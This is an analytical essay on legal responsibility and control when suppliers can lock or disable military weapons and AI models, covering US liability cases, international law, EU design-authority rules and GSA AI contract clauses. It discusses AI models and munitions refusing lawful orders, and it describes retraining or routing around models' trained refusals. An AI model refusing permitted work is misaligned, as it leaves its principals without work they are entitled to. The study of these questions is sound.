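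On that reasoning, a manufacturer would have a good defence if it locked the battery on the US government's written order, but not if it did so because its chief executive feared escalation. The dispute over who ordered the Starshield speed cap could therefore matter in court as well as in Congress. But the ruling does not remove the other obstacles that a foreign soldier's family would face in an American court.

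The family would usually also have to show that the soldier would more likely than not have lived without the lock. They might be able to show this if the battery normally stops 70 per cent of such missiles. If it stops 40 per cent, the claim will probably fail, even though on average four of every ten soldiers killed this way would have lived without the lock.

### A weapon refuses a lawful order

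Suppose an officer orders a munition to hit a truck carrying shells to an enemy gun. The order is lawful, but the munition's software misidentifies the truck as an ambulance and refuses. The gun keeps firing and kills several of the officer's soldiers.

A soldier who refused that order could face a court martial, but a court cannot punish a munition, and probably nobody has committed a crime. The law of war does not oblige anyone to carry out lawful attacks, so the officer and the buyer's state have not broken it. The supplier's state hasn't either, unless it promised the buyer a weapon without such a rule. The main question is whether the company owes the buyer or the families anything.

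The buyer's claim depends largely on what it ordered. If the contract required the munition to spare anything that looked like an ambulance, the buyer has to show that the software did this worse than the company promised. If the company added the rule without telling anyone, the buyer has a much better claim.

American courts look at similar facts when an injured person sues. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards against the water pressure, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier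 warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It added that an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number has not really chosen the hatch design, so the government would have no significant interest in protecting it.

A commercial AI model resembles the stock helicopter, because a defence ministry that licenses one has not specified what it will refuse. The ministry could hardly do so precisely, since nobody can list every wording that sets off a trained refusal. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied this defence to an engineering company sued over flooding after Hurricane Katrina, because the specifications for its work were not reasonably precise. A coded rule, such as a ban on strikes within 200 metres of a hospital, would meet that standard much more easily.

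A company loses the *Boyle* defence if it knows its software mistakes some trucks for ambulances and doesn't warn a government that is unaware of this. Anthropic was open with the Pentagon about its limits, as *Boyle* encourages suppliers to be about dangers. The D.C. Circuit still ruled against it, which gives other suppliers a reason to disclose less. *Boyle* also concerned equipment for American forces, and a foreign buyer's courts may apply quite different rules.

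The buyer had an earlier chance to find the fault. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Devitt (2023) notes in *Meaningful Human Command* that autonomous weapons trigger this review. But reviewers look for unlawful uses, so a munition that refuses too often could easily pass. An update that changes which targets the munition accepts arguably calls for another review, which the buyer cannot do properly if the supplier keeps the software secret.

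### A supplier leaves an unlawful attack alone

In the third case, one of the buyer's officers sends munitions to attack a crowded market. The supplier has received a credible warning and could lock the munitions, but it does nothing, and dozens of civilians die.

The officer has committed a war crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, the officer's superiors are also guilty if they knew or should have known about the crime and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The doctrine applies to people who have effective control over the offender. The supplier's technician may have control over the munitions but has none over the officer, so the doctrine doesn't apply to the technician. The buyer's state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for the attack.

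The supplier's state may also be responsible under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Article 16 covers a state that knowingly helps another state do something that would be unlawful for both. Moynihan (2016) mentions allegations against states that assisted American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan, so the help can be indirect. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* explains that the helping state is responsible only for its own conduct, so it would not necessarily have to compensate the victims for the whole attack.

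According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, the commission's commentary also requires that the helper intend to assist the unlawful act and that the help contribute significantly to it. Intent would often be hard to prove. A government that sold munitions for border defence and then ignored a warning has behaved badly, but it probably did not mean to help anyone attack a market.

It is also doubtful that leaving a weapon unlocked counts as help. For munitions already in the buyer's depot, the supplier's help arguably ended at delivery. But a supplier goes on providing a connected service. If a government knowingly keeps a satellite link running for a unit attacking a market, every further hour of service is new help.

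The United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) deals mostly with what a state knows before delivery. It forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it knows "at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians. A state that learns something new afterwards "is encouraged to reassess" its decision. The supplier's state in the third case has therefore not broken this ban by leaving the munitions unlocked. The treaty does not mention software updates or satellite links, and the United States has never ratified it.

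The ICRC's legal advisers argue that a state should be treated as knowing whatever it could normally be expected to know from information reasonably available to it (Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit, *Article 6.3*, 2022). If connected munitions had transmitted their positions over the market to the supplier's government, that government could hardly claim ignorance when deciding whether to license more munitions for the buyer.

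The treaty does not bind companies directly. However, Just Security's *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law in Arms-Transfer Decisions*, an excerpt from an ICRC report, warns that people who supply weapons for war crimes can face criminal liability even if their company obeyed its own country's laws. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling chemicals that Iraq made into mustard gas. That conviction was for active sales, and there seems to be no precedent for convicting a supplier merely for failing to switch a weapon off.

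### Does a switch create a duty?

A supplier that can disable a weapon remotely can stop someone from misusing it, and may receive data showing that misuse is about to happen. A rifle seller rarely has such warning and could not stop the misuse anyway. If power and knowledge create duties, the supplier has taken on a duty by keeping the ability to disable the weapon.

The law on genocide supports this argument best. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. The court held that this duty depends on a state's capacity to influence the people involved, and begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. But it awarded no compensation for the breach, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide. A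 supplier that could lock the weapons remotely would find it harder to argue that acting would have made no difference.

For other war crimes, the argument depends on the first article of the Geneva Conventions, where states promise to "respect and ensure respect" for the rules. The ICRC's *Arms transfers to parties to armed conflict* interprets this to mean that states must use their influence over others, and says arms suppliers have particular influence because they can withhold weapons and parts. On this reading, a state that sells rifles also has this duty because it can refuse the next shipment. A remote switch only increases what others can reasonably expect of the supplier.

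Hill-Cawthorne, in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions and the Method of Treaty Interpretation*, finds that support for the broad reading has grown since the 1960s, but that the ICRC's new commentaries have prompted some states to object. Schmitt and Watts (2020), who examined the original negotiations in *Common Article 1 and the Duty to "Ensure Respect"*, are sceptical of the broad reading. If the promise covers only a state's own forces and people, being able to switch off a buyer's weapons does not add to the state's obligations under it.

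Suppliers that can switch off their products remotely, such as SpaceX, also often know very little about what a customer intends. A law that punished suppliers only for what they knew would encourage them not to find out. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, a scholarly proposal, would remove this incentive for states by also holding them responsible for what they should have known. A strict version of that standard, applied to suppliers, would require them to monitor their customers' wars, which few buyers would tolerate. A duty to investigate specific, credible warnings seems more reasonable, and Microsoft did roughly that after the Guardian's report on Unit 8200.

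Closer control also puts the supplier's state at risk of becoming a party to the war. The ICRC's view is that supplying arms does not by itself make a state a party, but that effective involvement in military operations can. A government that approves each strike is closer to being a party than one that only delivers shells.

A supplier therefore probably has a duty to act in the clearest cases, when it has good evidence of a serious crime and can stop the crime without exposing the buyer's troops. A broader duty would leave a supplier open to blame for the first case if it acted too soon and for the third if it acted too late. Many companies would respond by giving up the switch or by using it only on a government's written order. Requiring a written order seems better, since it leaves the decision to officials who are supposed to answer to voters.

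### Does divided control leave nobody answerable?

Critics of autonomous weapons worry that when many people share control, each can blame the others. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a hypothetical weapon that adapts to battlefield data and then attacks a civilian car. The commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it might all deny responsibility. If a supplier could switch the weapon off, and a government could give that supplier orders, they might deny responsibility too. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, fear that such weapons create a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they cause.

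The worry is justified for criminal trials, because a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew or intended, and each of these people may have known only a small part. It is much less justified for states, because a state is responsible for an unlawful attack its forces launched even if nobody can establish which officer or engineer made the mistake. Boutin observes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that the debate has concentrated on individuals, with little discussion of states.

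In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the wreckage held an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. If they are right, no operator could have called it off, but Russia still chose to launch it.

Shared fault doesn't necessarily defeat a claim against a company either. The Army knew of the Bagram bomber's past involvement with the Taliban and approved him anyway, but the Supreme Court still let the suit against Fluor continue. The suit has not yet led to a finding that Fluor is liable, and few victims of a foreign war will reach an American court. Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law Addressing Compliance Gaps* (2026) argues that so few people in the arms trade are held to account because governments and arms makers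 share interests.

### Settling the limits in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders take responsibility before a weapon leaves their control. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would set out what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. The commander would first work through likely situations with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down fast decisions so that people can examine each one.

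The directive would describe the weapon, its permitted missions and operating conditions, and the records it must keep. It would also distinguish functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised. In the second case, that distinction would show whether the refusal came from the manufacturer's image recognition or from a threshold the commander had approved.

Devitt draws on medicine to explain what makes a signature count. A patient given misleading information has not really consented. Likewise, a commander cannot take responsibility for what a lock or refusal rule does if the supplier has hidden it. Any such directive should therefore include a signed statement from the supplier of who can stop the weapon, how, and which orders it may refuse.

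Devitt also acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to produce the results that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for. Conditions in war change at least as fast. Devitt replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind and can be limited to a few functions. This reply is more convincing for a torpedo hunting one warship than for a munition searching a town. A directive for a weapon also could not excuse a commander who later learned that the target was unlawful and could still cancel the attack.

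### Telling a refusal from a fault

In all three cases, someone has to find out why the weapon stopped or carried on. To the crew, a refusal, a broken part, jamming and a supplier's lock can look the same. Investigators could usually separate them with a few records:

| Cause | What the weapon should record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A valid order arrived, and a named rule or score blocked it | The stored image, run again through the same software version |
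| Fault | An error or a failed self-test | Maintenance records |
| Jamming | No valid signal, but strong radio noise | Other receivers nearby |
| Supplier action | A genuine stop command or a rejected login | The supplier's log of who changed what, and on whose orders |

Two causes can combine, as when a dirty lens makes a truck look like an ambulance and the software then refuses. Rerunning the software on the stored image would reproduce the refusal, and the maintenance records might show why the image was poor. A munition may destroy its records when it crashes. It could send a short summary while it has a link, or keep the last few entries in a toughened memory chip, though the chip adds cost to a cheap weapon.

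The buyer should hold the weapon's records, because they reveal its targets and positions. The supplier should hold a log of every stop command and every change to the service. Neither side should hold the only copy of records that could show it was at fault. Paragon reportedly had no access to its Italian customers' records, and Ukraine has no access to the Starshield settings.

As a partial remedy, both sides could send an independent custodian a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short number calculated from the log that changes if anyone alters an entry. The custodian would learn nothing about the targets but could later detect tampering. The fingerprint would not expose an entry that someone falsified or left out at the start, so investigators would still need to compare the two logs, since a genuine stop command should appear in both.

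Governments will resist opening such logs in court. The dissenting justices in the Fluor case warned that lawsuits could expose sensitive combat documents and take soldiers away from their duties, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A judge or inspector with a security clearance could read the logs in private, as long as they did not answer to the commanders under investigation.

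The Arms Trade Treaty requires states to keep their export records for at least ten years, but it has no such rule for records of how a weapon was used or stopped. Ten years may be too short for those records. Van Anraat sold his chemicals in the 1980s and was tried in 2005.

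## How buyers secure control over use

Many buyers try to ensure, before they sign a contract, that no supplier will be able to stop their weapons later. If an army has to investigate why its weapons stopped, it has already lost the use of them when it needed them. For aircraft and missiles, preventing this mostly means obtaining code, data and spare parts. For AI, it depends more on who holds the model and who decides when to change it.

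### Code, data and spare parts

Source code is the form of a program that engineers can read and edit. A buyer that has it can look for hidden locks, correct faults and connect weapons the supplier does not make. Its engineers also need the tools that turn the code into working software. Otherwise they can't be sure the aircraft runs the code they have read. Suppliers guard source code closely, and the buyer has to pay a permanent team to maintain whatever it changes. The Dutch defence ministry doubted it could do this even with a licence. Israel's right to install its own software on its F-35s is narrower than access to source code, but probably more useful to an air force that mainly wants to add its own equipment.

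A country that programs its own mission data can decide which radars its aircraft recognise, and doesn't have to tell an ally where it plans to fly. To do this, it needs a laboratory, skilled programmers and recent recordings of enemy radars. Italy's F-35 programmers still work in an American-run laboratory, and Britain failed to get its own laboratory after committing to the jet. A buyer has the best chance of securing the right to program its own mission data before it chooses an aircraft.

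Local repair requires manuals, drawings, test equipment and legal permission to use them. Even the American military often lacks these for weapons it owns. Both chambers of Congress put right-to-repair provisions in their drafts of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy, after a different version failed the year before. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) says both drafts would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights let the government use technical data itself and share it with another company for government work, such as repairs. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its draft would also let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data. Contractors that expect to lose repair work will probably charge more for the weapon.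 Foreign buyers would gain little, because the drafts cover what the American military buys for itself.

A stock of spare parts lets a buyer keep its weapons working for a time after supplies stop, and nobody can veto the use of those parts later. Finland negotiated a stock for its F-35s. If combat triples the rate at which an air force uses parts, a stock meant for six months of peacetime flying will last only two. Seals, batteries and explosives also deteriorate in storage, and a stock can't provide future radar data. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the shah's government in Iran before the 1979 revolution, then cut off the parts. Iran kept some of the jets flying for decades by drawing on stocks, stripping other jets, making parts at home and buying smuggled ones.

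Buying weapons from several countries limits how much of a buyer's arsenal any one of them can put out of use. India flies Russian Su-30 and French Rafale fighters, so neither Moscow nor Paris could by itself ground the whole air force. However, India has to pay for separate training, spares and workshops for each type. The protection is also incomplete. India builds the Tejas fighter itself, but the engine is American, and late engine deliveries have delayed the newest version.

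### The European Union's design authority rule

European governments have begun to make some public funding for weapons conditional on design authority, the power to change, repair and upgrade a weapon without the original supplier's consent. The condition applies to some purchases under Security Action for Europe (SAFE), an EU scheme that can lend member states up to €150 billion, mainly for joint arms purchases.

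The EU's SAFE regulation (2025/1106) requires contractors to be able to decide on the "definition, adaptation and evolution of the design" without restrictions from non-EU countries or companies. They must also have the legal authority to replace or remove any component subject to such restrictions.

The rule covers only the second of the regulation's two categories, which includes air and missile defence, naval systems, larger drones, military transport aircraft, space systems, electronic warfare and AI. The first category includes ammunition, missiles, artillery and small drones. A loitering munition could well belong in the first category, so a state might buy one with SAFE money even if its European maker needed an American company's permission to change the design. Neither category mentions fighter aircraft by name.

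In both categories, components from outside the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may make up at most 35 per cent of the cost of all components. An outside subcontractor can do between 15 and 35 per cent of the work by value if it already had a contract with the main contractor for the product, or if the main contractor promises to study, within two years, whether an unrestricted European part could replace the subcontractor's. The main contractor does not have to make the replacement.

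A purchase qualifies only if the contractors have design authority, and the regulation gives them no extra time to acquire it. States had to apply for loans by 30 November 2025. They could use the money for purchases made without a partner country only if they signed the contract by 30 May 2026. Loan payments can continue until the end of 2030. The EU can sign agreements with partner countries that adjust how the conditions apply to them.

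The EU was due to sign the regulation for a later, longer-term scheme, the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), on 17 December 2025. *EDIP at a glance* (2025) also lists design authority among the programme's conditions, with narrow exceptions. The ARES Group (2025), a network of researchers on the European arms industry, points out that every new EU programme reopens the argument over how far to include NATO allies outside the Union.

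The SAFE rule only partly protects buyers, because it gives control of the design to the contractor, which may be in another country. If Estonia buys an air-defence system from a French company, the US government cannot forbid a change to the design, but Estonia still needs the company to make the change. The right to remove an American chip also helps only if somebody makes a substitute. A commercial language model might not be covered by the rule, since it could count as one of the "other products for defence purposes", for which states only have to set "appropriate" conditions.

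### Keeping control of an AI model

A buyer can hold a complete working copy of an AI model, but not a fighter jet's whole supply chain. If the weights are on the buyer's own computers, the supplier cannot end the service or change the model overnight. Claude Gov came close to this arrangement, but other companies ran the platforms it used. A buyer that holds the weights must pay for powerful computers and the staff to run them, and must protect the weights from theft.

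Suppliers may also refuse to hand over the weights. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the American government, seems unwilling to force them. It spent much of 2026 writing a standard contract clause for language models, and the June draft stated that contractors need not disclose weights or source code, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

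Holding the weights also lets a buyer stay on one version of a model. A headquarters that has tested a version will want to keep using it until it has tested the next one. It should also keep the old weights, along with the prompts, filters and settings that worked with them, so that it can return to the old version if the new one does badly. But a model that is not updated goes out of date, as a mission data file does, and keeps any security flaws that the supplier has since corrected.

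An agency that uses a model in the cloud has to get such rights by contract. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The final clause took effect on 19 October. It requires 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the developer retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. These terms give an agency some time to prepare, but notice is much weaker protection than a right to keep the old model.

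Tests before each change can reveal new refusals if they resemble the work staff do. GSA's March draft would have let the government run its own automated tests at any time and keep the questions secret, making it hard for a supplier to train a model to pass them.

The Pentagon is moving more slowly. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires it to develop a common way of assessing its AI models. The framework is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems not until January 2028, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Developers will probably have replaced most of today's models by then. The act also counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool used by 50 specialists might not be assessed.

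Having a second supplier ready limits the damage if the first one withdraws. The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. The second model has to pass the agency's tests and work with its data before it can replace the first, so a signed contract alone is not enough. The agency therefore pays for two systems and uses one of them much less. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, he gave those that relied on it six months, which suggests how long a switch might take without preparation. Having two suppliers gives little protection if both use the same cloud provider or have trained their models to refuse the same requests.

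Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the buyer the most freedom, because the developer cannot take back a copy and the buyer can retrain it. But EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b kept nearly all of the original's refusals, so a buyer that wants fewer refusals has to train the model specifically to reduce them. The buyer also has to do its own maintenance, and cannot rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights.

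American law adds limits based on where a model comes from. The 2026 defence act bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The GSA clause also has terms about foreign origin and control, but Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that contractors need not pass these on to models that meet GSA's definition of "fully open".

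### A proposal for replaceable models

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, try to combine several of these measures in one design. By decision sovereignty they mean that the state controls its own policy, its choice of models and versions, the rules for refusal, the records and the final approval of any action. They list five routes by which a supplier could weaken that control, even without meaning any harm. The remedies below draw on their design and on the measures above:

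| Route | What happens | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy injection | Usage terms, filters or trained refusals limit what the model does | Keep the rules for military use in software the state controls |
| Version drift | An update changes the model's answers or refusals | Fix the version and keep the old one |
| Withdrawal leverage | The supplier can suspend access, delay it or raise the price | Have a tested replacement ready |
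| Audit asymmetry | Only the supplier can find out why the model refused | Keep full logs and run independent tests |
| Normative drift through convenience | Staff adapt their work to what the model will do | Practise with other models, and with none |

The last route is the easiest to overlook. If a model often declines to discuss a certain kind of operation, planners may gradually stop proposing it, and the logs will then show no refusals.

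The proposed design has six layers. When a headquarters asks about the truck beside the clinic, the first layer labels each incoming report with its source and reliability. In the second, a commercial model drafts an assessment. The third is state-controlled software that chooses which model gets the question and can send it to another if that model refuses. The fourth applies the state's own rules, such as a check for medical sites. In the fifth, an authorised person decides whether to act. The sixth records the model version, the prompts and each decision, so investigators can trace a mistake and engineers can return to an earlier version. Every model must answer in the same format, so the state can replace one without rebuilding the rest.

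Wei and Shu's design is a proposal, and they describe their argument for it as conceptual rather than experimental. They withhold its inner workings as trade secrets, which makes the design hard for others to test. Shu is affiliated with an institute named after the approach they recommend, so he has an interest in its success.

The design has two further weaknesses. The state's software can send a refused question elsewhere, but it may not detect when a model's answer omits an option without any indication. Because a person has to approve each consequential action, the design also suits a headquarters far better than a drone that has lost its link. Even so, Wei and Shu offer a good test for any military AI purchase: whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

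### American rules on refusal

GSA's March draft went furthest towards banning suppliers' limits. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", close to the wording Hegseth had ordered for defence contracts. The draft also said the system "must not refuse" to produce answers because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but it did not require anyone to retrain a model.

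A supplier would therefore have had to set aside its usage policy and the filters that enforced it, but could have kept trained refusals. In the veterans' test, explicit refusals were far more common than the blank answers that filters probably caused. So the draft would have removed the refusals that are easiest to switch off and probably left most of the others.

GSA narrowed the licence after contractors objected. The June version, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), limited the licence to "the specific purposes and scope of work" in each contract. That version also restricted the government to the model's commercially available features unless the contract specified otherwise, so an agency might well have received the model with its usual refusals.

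The final clause still takes precedence over a supplier's commercial terms, so a usage policy cannot cancel a right that the clause grants. These rights include a right to "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight and intervention, a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA's experience suggests that even a very large customer may have to compromise when it wants the same models as everyone else.

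The White House has taken a stricter approach to defence and intelligence. Its memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as covering AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The Pentagon can also rely on the September appeals ruling that such limits can make a company a supply chain risk.

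But the memorandum lets an agency keep using an offending company for up to a year if national security requires it, and the agency must report the exception to the White House within 30 days. The exception seems to exist because some suppliers would be hard to replace.

Members of Congress have proposed legal limits that would apply whichever company supplied the AI. The most important proposal is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it would require ways for operators to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and end an attack. The systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

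Democrats wrote much of this text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would give commanders, but not the supplier, the means to stop a weapon, which is compatible with the White House's policy. It does not require weapons to refuse unlawful orders. It relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition. The office that would test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

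Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would add requirements for the Pentagon to meet before using AI for targeting or in autonomous weapons. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each application in writing. The Pentagon would have to test the application under realistic conditions and have procedures for overriding it and for continuing the mission if it failed. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first use of each kind of application.

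The House draft gives the Pentagon more freedom. The Pentagon would have a year to update its policy, which would have to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill, partly because of a dispute over Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Until Congress passes such limits, the Pentagon can rewrite most of its own limits, though the 2026 act requires it to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its review of an autonomous weapon.

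### What disappears with the supplier's control

Every step that frees a buyer from its supplier also removes a way to stop misuse. Microsoft could cut off part of Unit 8200's service because the unit was using Microsoft's computers. If the unit had run the same tools on its own servers, the Guardian's report would have embarrassed Microsoft, but the company would have had no service to cut off.

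Resale also becomes harder to detect. American inspectors count sensitive weapons by serial number, so they can notice when a buyer has passed on a missile. They could not detect the resale of a model's weights this way, because the buyer can pass on a copy and keep the original. A country with its own workshops and parts could also keep resold aircraft flying for a customer the original supplier would have refused.

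Independence can also help whoever captures the weapon. Ukraine could shut out smuggled Starlink terminals because they depended on SpaceX's network. A captured drone that carries its own model and needs no code to operate can keep working for its new owner until it breaks or its model becomes useless. A government can also lose all its weapons at once when it falls. The F-14s that the shah of Iran bought served the revolutionaries who overthrew him, and in 2007 the Pentagon was still shredding its own retired F-14s so that their parts would not reach Iran.

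Losing the supplier's check on misuse matters less where something else restrains the buyer. The Netherlands has independent courts and a parliament that scrutinises the government, so it could probably do without American supervision. A government that jails its critics may face no other outside check, although the United States has rarely used its legal powers against misuse. Suppliers also use their control for purposes unrelated to misuse, as when the United States cut support for Ukraine to push it towards peace talks.

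A supplier that gives up control after delivery has to be more careful beforehand. A company that hands over a model's weights can refuse to supply the next version, but it cannot make the buyer stop using the version it already has, much as a state that sells artillery shells cannot stop the buyer from firing them.
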